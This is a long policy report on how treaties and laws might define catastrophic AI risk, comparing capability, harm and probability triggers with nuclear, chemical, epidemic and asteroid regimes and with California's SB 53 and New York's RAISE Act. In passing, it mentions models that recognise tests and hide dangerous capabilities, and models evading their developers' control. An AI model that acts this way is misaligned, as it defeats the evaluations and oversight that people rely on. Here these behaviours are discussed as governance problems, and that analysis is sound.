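# Defining catastrophic AI risk by capability, by outcome or by probability

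## Three ways to define catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system causes, or helps someone cause, harm on a very large scale. Examples include help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack that shuts down an essential service, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, urged UN members to cooperate on safety standards, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). The same month Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), a former president of Ireland and a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, called in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* for the world to govern AI as it has governed nuclear weapons and infectious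 diseases.

Any treaty or law that gives a body authority over catastrophic AI risks needs to define which risks that authority covers. If the definition is too narrow, the body may have no power to deal with a danger its staff see coming, and if it is too broad, governments may refuse to sign.

There are three main ways to define catastrophic AI risk. A capability-based definition applies when a model can perform a specified dangerous task at a specified level, whether or not anyone has been harmed. An outcome-based definition specifies an amount of harm. Its realised-harm version applies only once that harm has occurred, while its foreseen-harm version applies when people can expect it. A probability-based definition applies when the estimated likelihood of a harm, combined with its size, exceeds a specified limit.

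### From training compute to harm

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for frontier AI, uses the same definition. A model that can break into industrial control systems is a hazard, and a blackout in which people die is a harm. Likelihood is how probable the harm is, and severity is how bad it would be. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones.

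International standards define "risk" differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm. The safety definition is plainly the right one for a treaty about catastrophes, and the treaty should include it explicitly.

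Several steps can lead from building a model to a catastrophe. A developer spends computing power on training, which produces a model with certain capabilities. Someone then decides whether to keep the model inside the company, offer it to vetted users, offer it to the public, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up the model, with which anyone can run and alter it). People then use the model, some with bad intentions, and the defences against harm may fail.

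Training compute, capability and real-world outcomes are only loosely linked. More training compute has generally gone with more capability, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, found that recent gains have come increasingly from work after the initial training and from extra computation while the model is in use. Training compute is therefore a weaker guide to a model's capability than it once was. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world.

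How a model is released also matters a good deal. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) treat release as a multiplier on harm. The multiplier is 1 for public access through a company's servers and below 1 for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for published weights, because outsiders can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. These values are assumptions rather than measurements, though it seems hard to dispute that more open release increases the potential harm.

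Each kind of definition measures a different part of this chain. A capability-based definition measures what the model can do, which a tester can check before release. A realised-harm definition measures harm that has already occurred, in deaths or financial losses. A foreseen-harm definition relies on predicting such harm from an earlier point in the chain. A probability-based definition needs an estimate for every step from capability to harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as mapping the causal pathways from hazard to harm, then quantifying their likelihood and severity. It also reports that experts have not agreed on the state of the art.

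### One model under each definition

Suppose a developer trains a model that might help someone attack a power grid. The figures in this example are invented. The harm floor, the smallest harm that counts as catastrophic, is a blackout that kills more than 50 people, close to the floor in California's SB 53. The capability clause applies if the model, working alone, takes over the circuit breakers in a full replica of a utility's control network in at least one attempt out of ten. The probability clause applies if the model adds more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of such a blackout.

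| Situation | Capability | Realised harm | Foreseen harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and the developer keeps it in-house (added chance 1 in 20,000) | Yes | No | No | No |
| The developer publishes the weights (1 in 200) | Yes | No | Arguable | Yes |
| After publication, utilities cut remote access to their breakers (1 in 5,000) | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
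| Utilities do nothing, and attackers using the model cause a blackout that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weaker model fails all ten attempts, but coaches a great many amateurs (1 in 300) | No | No | Arguable | Yes |

The entries marked "arguable" are there because of the word "expect". A grid engineer would consider an added chance of 1 in 200 a year foreseeable, but a judge may consider it remote. A foreseen-harm definition implies a probability threshold without stating the number, so someone eventually has to choose one.

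The table also shows the two errors that can result from any trigger, meaning the observable fact or finding that gives a body the power or duty to act. A false alarm is acting when there was no catastrophic danger. The body has probably raised one if it intervenes under the capability clause after the utilities have secured their breakers. A miss is failing to act when there was such a danger, as would happen under the capability clause with the weaker model. Lowering the pass mark from one success in ten to one in a hundred would catch more dangerous models, but also more models that nobody needed to worry about. Changing the pass mark reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better information about the later steps in the chain.

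The probability column looks best here only because the example supplies the true probabilities. In practice, a body would have to estimate them, and two competent teams might well differ by a factor of ten, which is enough to change several of the answers.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Much of the policy literature uses thresholds rather than definitions. In 2024 Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguished three kinds by what they measure, and proposed a different use for each. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. Compute is a poor proxy for risk, but a developer knows the figure even before training starts, so it can serve as a first filter for which models to examine. Capability is a better proxy and is easier to evaluate than risk itself, so a capability threshold is better suited to triggering extra safety measures. A risk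 threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm. It is the closest of the three to what people care about, but also the hardest to apply.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an association of AI developers, reaches much the same ranking. It notes that a compute limit can miss small models with harmful capabilities while giving evaluators too many large, benign ones to review. It contrasts risk thresholds for AI with those in aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier models.

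These thresholds fit the three definitions imperfectly. A compute threshold only selects models for closer examination; it does not define catastrophic risk, because computation is not itself a harm. A risk threshold is the number in a probability-based definition. None of the three thresholds corresponds to the outcome-based definition, though the Frontier Model Forum describes a newer "outcome-based" approach in which a developer lists intolerable outcomes, writes threat scenarios that lead to them, and tests whether its model could uniquely enable one. In the terms used here, that approach combines a foreseen-harm definition with capability tests.

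Capability thresholds are also ambiguous about whether safeguards count. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define them by a model's capabilities together with adequate safeguards, but acknowledge that other people mean the capabilities alone. If the grid-attacking model refuses every request from the public to attack a grid, a definition that counts safeguards may place it outside the clause until someone finds a way around the refusals. Under a strictly capability-based definition, safeguards don't affect whether the clause applies, only what the body should then do.

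### What companies chose after Seoul

The nearest thing to an international text on defining catastrophic AI risk leaves the choice of definition open. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to voluntary commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a limit is reached. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, each company would also set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation, and explain how it had arrived at them. In the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

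The commitments allow companies to define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors. The only firm requirement is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model can lose coverage when newer models surpass it, even if it is just as dangerous as before, so a drafter who copies the wording should consider older models.

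According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation.

Most companies have chosen to define catastrophic risk by capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies, according to a count cited by Anterola and colleagues. Typically, if a model's measured capability crosses a threshold, the company applies stated safeguards. The wording of the thresholds varies a great deal, even for the same risk. For cyberattacks, the threshold in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". In Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, it is a model that gives enough help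 with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues class OpenAI's wording as capability-oriented and Google DeepMind's as outcome-oriented, and conclude that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without yet crossing Google DeepMind's. One might equally read "expected harm" as a probability-based definition that omits the numbers.

Companies' frameworks often lack numbers. OpenAI's framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparative assessment, found no quantitative probability attached to any specific risk. An international body could not simply adopt the companies' definitions, because the companies do not share a single definition.

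### Scope, trigger and liability

Part of the disagreement about definitions is about their purpose. A definition can set the scope of a mandate, which determines what a body may study, discuss and collect information about. It can also act as a trigger, or assign liability by determining who pays after something goes wrong.

The power grid example shows why scope, triggers and liability need different definitions. For scope, "AI systems that could contribute to a prolonged failure of essential services" may be good enough. It is vague, but if it covers a harmless model, the developer only has to answer a few questions. A trigger needs something that an official can establish on a particular day, such as the result of the replica test. If realised harm were the only trigger, the body would step in only after people had died. Liability needs a harm that a court can count and trace back to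 the model, and by that stage there is time to argue about causes. Assigning liability on capability alone would make a developer pay damages when there were no victims.

When a threshold triggers an action, the severity of that action also matters, because a risk estimate too uncertain to justify a ban may still justify an inspection. Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents strongly favoured closer scrutiny before deployment for a system that exceeds a risk threshold, with a mean of 1.49. The mean was exactly zero for automatically barring such a system from deployment, mainly because respondents distrusted current methods of estimating risk.

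### Four tests for a definition

Whichever job a definition does, four questions help in judging it.

*Can an outsider verify it?* Of the survey's 98 statements, the one with the most support, at 1.56, was that external actors should be able to verify thresholds. The respondents came from the OECD's expert network and from among well-cited AI researchers. The survey did not ask them whether thresholds were the right tool, so the result is evidence of what informed people want from a threshold rather than of what works. In practice, companies often rely on private tests that third parties cannot repeat, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

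*Can it be manipulated?* The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set came second in the survey, at 1.54. Respondents also expected companies to play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44), and they agreed that Goodhart's law applies (1.20), which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and a model that behaves differently under test could hide a dangerous capability even from an honest developer.

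A definition can also be judged by whether it works before harm occurs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The dilemma is sharper for models with published weights, because nobody can recall the weights. For such a model, a clause that takes effect a month after publication is not much better than one that takes effect after the harm, such as a blackout.

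A definition can be verifiable, robust and early and still miss the dangers that matter. Developers tend to set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for autonomy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which summarises a discussion convened by the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that participants warned of groupthink about that list. Loss of control fits the list badly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that companies had set thresholds for related abilities, such as automated AI research and deception, without framing them in terms of losing control. Thresholds for single capabilities also tend to overlook combinations. A model might fall slightly below the thresholds for breaking into networks and for evading its operators, yet the two abilities together could be worse than either one well above its threshold.

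## What allows existing international bodies to act

International bodies already have authority over several dangers that could kill very large numbers of people, including nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, epidemics and asteroids. In each case, governments had to agree on what would let the body act. Most of these bodies ended up with two triggers. An easily established fact justifies a closer look, and a finding that is harder to establish leads to consequences.

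### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. It plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This amount is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). It is 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium, which would need further processing before use in a bomb.

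The agency also estimates how long a state that has already built and tested the necessary plants would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. Its estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. According to an IAEA booklet from the early 1980s, the agency provisionally set its detection times, meaning how quickly inspectors should notice a loss, to about the same lengths. Inspectors therefore need to check a material more often if a state could use it sooner.

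According to the booklet, the amounts come from a 1967 United Nations report on how much material a single device requires, with an allowance for losses in manufacture. They are based on a state building its first bomb. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) argued that the amounts were far too high even for that. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tonnes of TNT (20 kilotons). They estimated that 3 kg in the same design would still have produced one kiloton, and that a skilled designer could get the same yield from 1 kg. They asked the IAEA to cut its amounts to about one-eighth.

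The IAEA declined to lower the amounts, citing the cost of inspections and technical factors. Its spokesman told a newspaper that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high, but that member states set the benchmarks. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, disagreed with the critics because he doubted that terrorists could match what sophisticated designers could do with less material. The amounts remain the same today. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, calculates that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, which makes any change a political question for an underfunded agency. The US Department of Energy uses a plutonium figure of 4 kg for its own purposes.

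So the number depends partly on budgets and on what instruments can measure, not on physics alone. The booklet put measurement error at around 1% of the material in a plant, which in a large plant can exceed a significant quantity. The agency therefore set its detection goal as high as five significant quantities at a few plants handling low-enriched uranium. Cochran and Paine give the example of a plant where 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment and the operator can measure it to within 10%. After five years the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, almost enough to hide a significant quantity. If the limit were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year.

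The significant quantity resembles a capability-based definition because it applies whether or not the state wants a bomb. But it measures an ingredient, so a compute threshold may be the closer parallel. Measuring the ingredient works for nuclear weapons because they require fissile material, and physics sets a minimum amount. Computing power has no comparable link to danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on large training runs but acknowledges that nobody knows at what scale training becomes particularly dangerous.

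Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors may report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency "is not able to verify" that the state has diverted nothing to weapons (Carlson 2022, *IAEA safeguards*). The negotiators chose this wording because inspectors were unlikely ever to find a finished weapon, and requiring definitive proof would have left the Board powerless. The Board still needs evidence, and a missing significant quantity does not automatically put a state in breach. In Carlson's view, the Board cannot treat every unexplained use of material as diversion; diversion must be more likely than not, and the state must have a chance to explain. The agency reported six states between 1991 and 2011, beginning with Iraq and ending with Syria.

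According to the IAEA booklet, a state can also cause this situation by refusing inspectors, restricting their access, blocking their equipment or failing to report material. This seems to be the part of the nuclear system most worth copying for AI. Under a similar rule, a developer's refusal to let testers examine a model properly would itself give the body grounds to act, so the developer would gain much less by hiding things.

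### A cap on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, is closer to a pure capability limit. It prohibits underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017), so designers could no longer test their largest warheads at full power. The treaty created no international body, and each government monitored the other's tests with seismometers.

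A seismometer measures how much the ground shakes, which depends on the rock as well as the size of the explosion. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange geological data about their test sites. They also agreed to exchange the yields of certain tests, so that each could calibrate its instruments against explosions of known size.

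Designers could not predict yields exactly either. A test planned for 140 kilotons might come out at 155. The two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. An AI treaty with a numerical threshold would need a similar allowance, since a model's score can vary from one run of a test to the next. A state could abuse such an allowance by exceeding the limit on purpose and calling it an accident, which is why the United States said it would review each breach for signs of a pattern.

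Both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit, but the treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after they had negotiated a new protocol on verification. The protocol allowed on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and measurement of the shock wave close to the explosion for those above 50 kilotons.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines lists of specific chemicals with a much broader definition, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Article II treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose such as industry or medicine. The types and quantities must also be consistent with that purpose.

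The lists, or schedules, mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and VX, which have almost no peaceful use, and a state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals such as phosgene, which industry makes in bulk. A state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, and routine inspections start above 200 tonnes.

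Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, because factories and waterworks everywhere use it, but it still counts as a chemical weapon when someone uses it to attack people. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the convention, were therefore able to conclude that Syrian government forces had used chlorine as a chemical weapon in Douma in 2018. The broad definition also covers chemicals that governments have not yet listed. Using a Novichok nerve agent as a weapon was already illegal when attackers did so in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, although governments agreed to add that family of agents to Schedule 1 only in November 2019.

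Intent is hard to prove, however. The convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. No member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, apparently because governments are reluctant to accuse each other even when the rules make it easy.

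The schedules work like a list of dangerous capabilities, but the general purpose criterion does not fit any of the three kinds of definition. It would also transfer poorly to AI, because most developers of general-purpose models intend lawful uses, and a loss of control could cause harm that nobody intended. Pairing a short list with a broader definition is more useful than the criterion itself, because the list can direct routine inspections while the definition keeps unlisted dangers within the body's authority.

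### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, the rules under which states report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), rely on judgement. Annex 2 has officials ask four questions about an event:

- Is its public health impact serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

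If the answer to any two questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A single case of smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza is enough to require notification.

After WHO is notified of an event, its Director-General decides separately whether it is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. A committee of experts advises the Director-General, who can overrule it. This happened with mpox in July 2022, when the Director-General declared an emergency although most of the committee's members were opposed. The declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which states are not obliged to follow. Governments might not have left this decision to one person if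 the recommendations had been binding.

This definition is based on foreseen harm, with probabilities expressed in words rather than numbers. Its great advantage is that it works for a disease nobody has seen before, but people interpret "significant risk" differently. When the committee met on COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members were divided, and the declaration came a week later. The fourth question also gives governments a reason to delay reporting an outbreak, because a prompt report may bring on the travel and trade restrictions that the question covers. An AI developer that reports a dangerous capability would face much the same problem.

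Amendments that took effect for most member states in September 2025 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It applies when a communicable disease spreads widely in several states, overwhelms their health systems, causes substantial social or economic disruption, and requires rapid, coordinated international action. A high risk is enough to meet any of the first three conditions, so the Director-General does not have to wait for hospitals to fill up. The amendments do not specify how high the risk has to be.

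### Nuclear accidents

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale is probably the closest existing thing to a realised-harm definition. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The top levels depend mainly on how much radioactive material has escaped. A failure of safety systems that harms nobody can reach level 3 at most, so the scale records some near misses.

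The country where a nuclear event happens rates it on the scale. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then at level 5, and raised it to 7 a month after the accident began, when officials had better estimates of the release. That would have been far too slow to trigger emergency action, but the scale exists to inform the public, and a rating gives nobody new powers. The duty to warn other countries comes from a separate 1986 convention, for which governments chose foreseen harm as the trigger. It covers accidents that have caused, or may cause, a release across borders that could affect another state's safety.

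### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Only the asteroid rules use an explicit probability. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a group of observatories and institutes that track asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that could try to deflect one. In 2017 they agreed on three limits, which SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out:

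| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 m | No limit |
| Preparations on the ground begin | Above 10% | Above 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Above 1% | Above 50 m | Within 50 years |

The rules use an object's size as a proxy for the severity of an impact. The 20-metre limit is low because an object of about 18 metres caused surprising damage at Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013. SMPAG describes the 1% in the first rule as a compromise between being alarmist and warning too late, and as a figure that governments and individuals can understand.

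A telescope in Chile first reported asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By 27 January 2025, the estimated chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 had reached 1.2%. Centres at NASA and the European Space Agency, and a third called NEODyS, calculated the orbit independently. The *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) began preparing a formal notice once all three put the chance above 1%.

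The notice went out on 29 January. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the probability of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to cause blast damage up to 50 km away. The possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific to South Asia. At a meeting the following week, IAWN (2025) noted that it had never had to issue such a notice before. The UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs then informed all member states, according to the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish foundation concerned with global risks.

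SMPAG met in Vienna on 5 and 6 February. IT-Online, a South African news site, reported that the asteroid met the criteria for activating both groups because it was probably larger than 50 metres. Its estimated size range extended above and below that limit, and the possible impact was almost eight years away. SMPAG still had to decide how to respond. It considered the same facts, concluded that it was too early for immediate action, and kept monitoring the asteroid.

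The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. It fell below 1% three days later and was 0.004%, or about 1 in 26,000, by 23 February, as IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) reported the next day. The Webb space telescope measured the asteroid in March, and IAWN's page on it, *2024 YR4*, gives its size as 60 metres, plus or minus 7. That was probably big enough for mission planning, but by then the asteroid no longer needed to be deflected.

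ESA had cautioned that such estimates often rise before dropping to zero. As a simplified example, suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1.2 million km long that includes Earth, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 km across, so the chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. If further observations shorten the line so that it no longer includes Earth, the chance falls almost to zero.

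The fact that the asteroid will miss does not make the January notice a failure. If a body issues warnings at a probability of just over 1%, about 99 in 100 of the asteroids it warns about should miss. One case provides almost no evidence about whether the probabilities are right, so checking them would take a long series of forecasts.

The asteroid rules have a gap because they set separate limits for probability and size. An 11-metre asteroid with a 1.1% chance of impact requires a warning, but a one-kilometre asteroid with a 0.9% chance does not, even though its expected harm (the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability) is far larger. This matters for AI, where the worst outcomes may well be among the less likely ones. A drafter who adapts the asteroid rule for AI should lower the probability limit as the possible harm grows.

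### How the triggers compare

The table applies the four tests from the previous section to each trigger.

| Trigger and nearest kind of definition | Can an outsider verify it? | How could someone manipulate it? | Does it work before harm? | What does it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity (capability, measured by ingredient) | Yes, within measurement error | False records, dummy fuel, small diversions from many plants | Yes | Bombs that need less than 8 kg of plutonium |
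| 150-kiloton cap (capability) | Approximately | Deliberate "accidental" breaches | Yes | Weapons that need no larger test |
| Chemical schedules and purpose (list plus intent) | Listed chemicals, yes; intent, with difficulty | False claims about purpose | Yes | Little on paper |
| Health emergency (foreseen harm) | Partly | Late or incomplete reporting | Before most of the harm | Little on paper, but much depends on judgement |
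| Nuclear event scale (mostly realised harm) | Eventually | A country rates its own accident | Rarely | Serious dangers that have not yet caused a release |
| Asteroid warning (probability) | Yes | Hardly at all | Yes | Huge asteroids just below 1% |

The health and chemical rules cover the most dangers, but the terms that make them so broad are hard to verify. The nuclear material rule is easier to check, but a state that knows the limit can try to stay under it. The IAEA recognised that a state could take less than a significant quantity from each of many plants. It thought this would be unattractive to the state because so many people would have to cooperate, and it judged that inspections thorough enough to rule it out would be politically unacceptable. An AI developer could split up a dangerous capability more easily, for example by releasing two models that are dangerous only when used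 together.

The asteroid rule does well on almost everything, but mostly because of the nature of asteroids. Astronomers agree on the physics of orbits and have tested it against a long record of predictions, so three centres working separately could reach the same answer. They also had the same data, because observatories around the world send their measurements to a clearing house, the Minor Planet Center. IAWN could say in advance when better information would arrive, because observers could follow 2024 YR4 until April 2025 and then again from June 2028.

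Unlike an asteroid, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, and its developer has money at stake in the result, whereas nobody profits from a low estimate of an asteroid's risk. Attackers and defenders also change their behaviour once an assessment is public. There is no accepted way to model how a capability leads to a catastrophe, and the developer usually holds most of the relevant data. Another three months of testing might not settle the matter, particularly if the developer updates the model in the meantime.

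Governments could adopt a treaty that requires developers to give several independent institutes the same access to a model, and lets an international body act when the institutes' findings agree, as IAWN did with its three centres. The treaty could also provide for calibration, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty did. Developers would give the institutes older models and records of how people had misused them, and the institutes would check whether their tests had identified the right dangers. This would help most with frequent, smaller harms, since there are few catastrophes to calibrate against.

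Shared access would not produce an agreed theory of the risk. Three institutes might all find that a model can break into a power company's network and still all be wrong about how likely a deadly blackout is. For now, agreement between testers therefore better supports a trigger based on what a model can do than one based on the probability of catastrophe.

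## Defining the risk by the harm done

California and New York both define catastrophic AI risk by harm, and their definitions have been almost identical since March 2026. Anyone drafting an outcome-based clause for an international body will probably start from the states' wording, and will have to revisit the choice behind nearly every phrase.

California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to a large harm. To count, the harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

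- provides expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition mainly determines what developers have to write about. A company with revenue above $500 million a year that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new model, summarise its assessments of those risks. A fairly vague definition is tolerable for this purpose because it doesn't stop a company from releasing a model.

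### A probability without a number

The words "foreseeable and material" make this a foreseen-harm definition. Such definitions imply a probability, but the law gives no figure for it and no period over which to measure it.

As an invented example, suppose a model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 people. That may be too remote to count as material. Over ten years, the added chance is about 1 in 1,000. If developers release twenty such models, the chance that at least one leads to an attack in that time is about 1 in 50, which most people would surely consider material. But the definition covers the risk from one developer's model at a time, so no company has to assess the combined risk.

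In California, each large developer fills this gap by setting its own thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The statute's harm-based definition therefore becomes a capability-based one in the company's framework. An international body with the power to stop a release could not work this way, because two inspectors could agree on their estimate of a risk but disagree on whether it was material, and the developer would have good grounds for challenging either of them.

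### Counting people and money

Deaths are the simplest unit because most countries already record them and they mean the same thing everywhere. But a clause that counted only deaths would leave out a nerve-agent attack that disabled thousands of people and killed a few. Under SB 53, a serious injury counts as much as a death, so 51 serious injuries are enough to meet the threshold. The law's definitions do not include "serious injury", and summaries of the law tend to omit injuries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 analysis for legislators, refers to "more than 50 deaths". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the law, uses "greater than 50 fatalities".

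Financial harm is harder to define. SB 53 counts damage to tangible or intangible property, so a model's theft of a company's designs could count toward the threshold, but a fall in the value of shares does not. It is less clear whether lost income counts. A week-long blackout might destroy very little property and still cost a country several billion dollars in lost production. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most severe risks, counts "economic damage", which would include lost production.

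The broader term seems better for a treaty. The drafter should link the sum to inflation, because at 3% inflation a fixed amount loses half its value in about 23 years. Some small countries produce less than $1 billion a year, so they may need a separate floor, such as a share of national output.

A definition that sets separate limits for deaths and property damage can also miss an incident that falls just short of both. An incident that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither of SB 53's limits. The drafter could close this gap by dividing each harm by its limit and counting any incident where the results add up to more than 1. This incident would count, since 45/50 plus 0.9/1 is 1.8.

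### The size of the floor

In the committee's analysis of the July 2025 draft, the threshold is more than 100 people, with the same $1 billion. By September the number of people had dropped to 50. New York made a similar change. According to the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the state's RAISE Act originally covered "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage.

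*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced "critical harm" with California's definition, including its 50-person threshold. The amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Companies' own thresholds are much higher. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, severe harm starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the company's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, uses California's threshold. OpenAI therefore works with two definitions, and the threshold in the first is at least 20 times higher in people and at least 100 times higher in money. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as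 still "the foundation" for its handling of the most serious risks.

Anthropic's 2023 policy gave much the same figures as examples of a catastrophe. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives no general figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves legal definitions to separate documents.

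Researchers on global catastrophes have set even higher thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), wrote that a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would count as a global catastrophe, but one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not. They deliberately left the range in between vague.

| Definition | People | Money | Money divided by people |
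|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as first signed | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |
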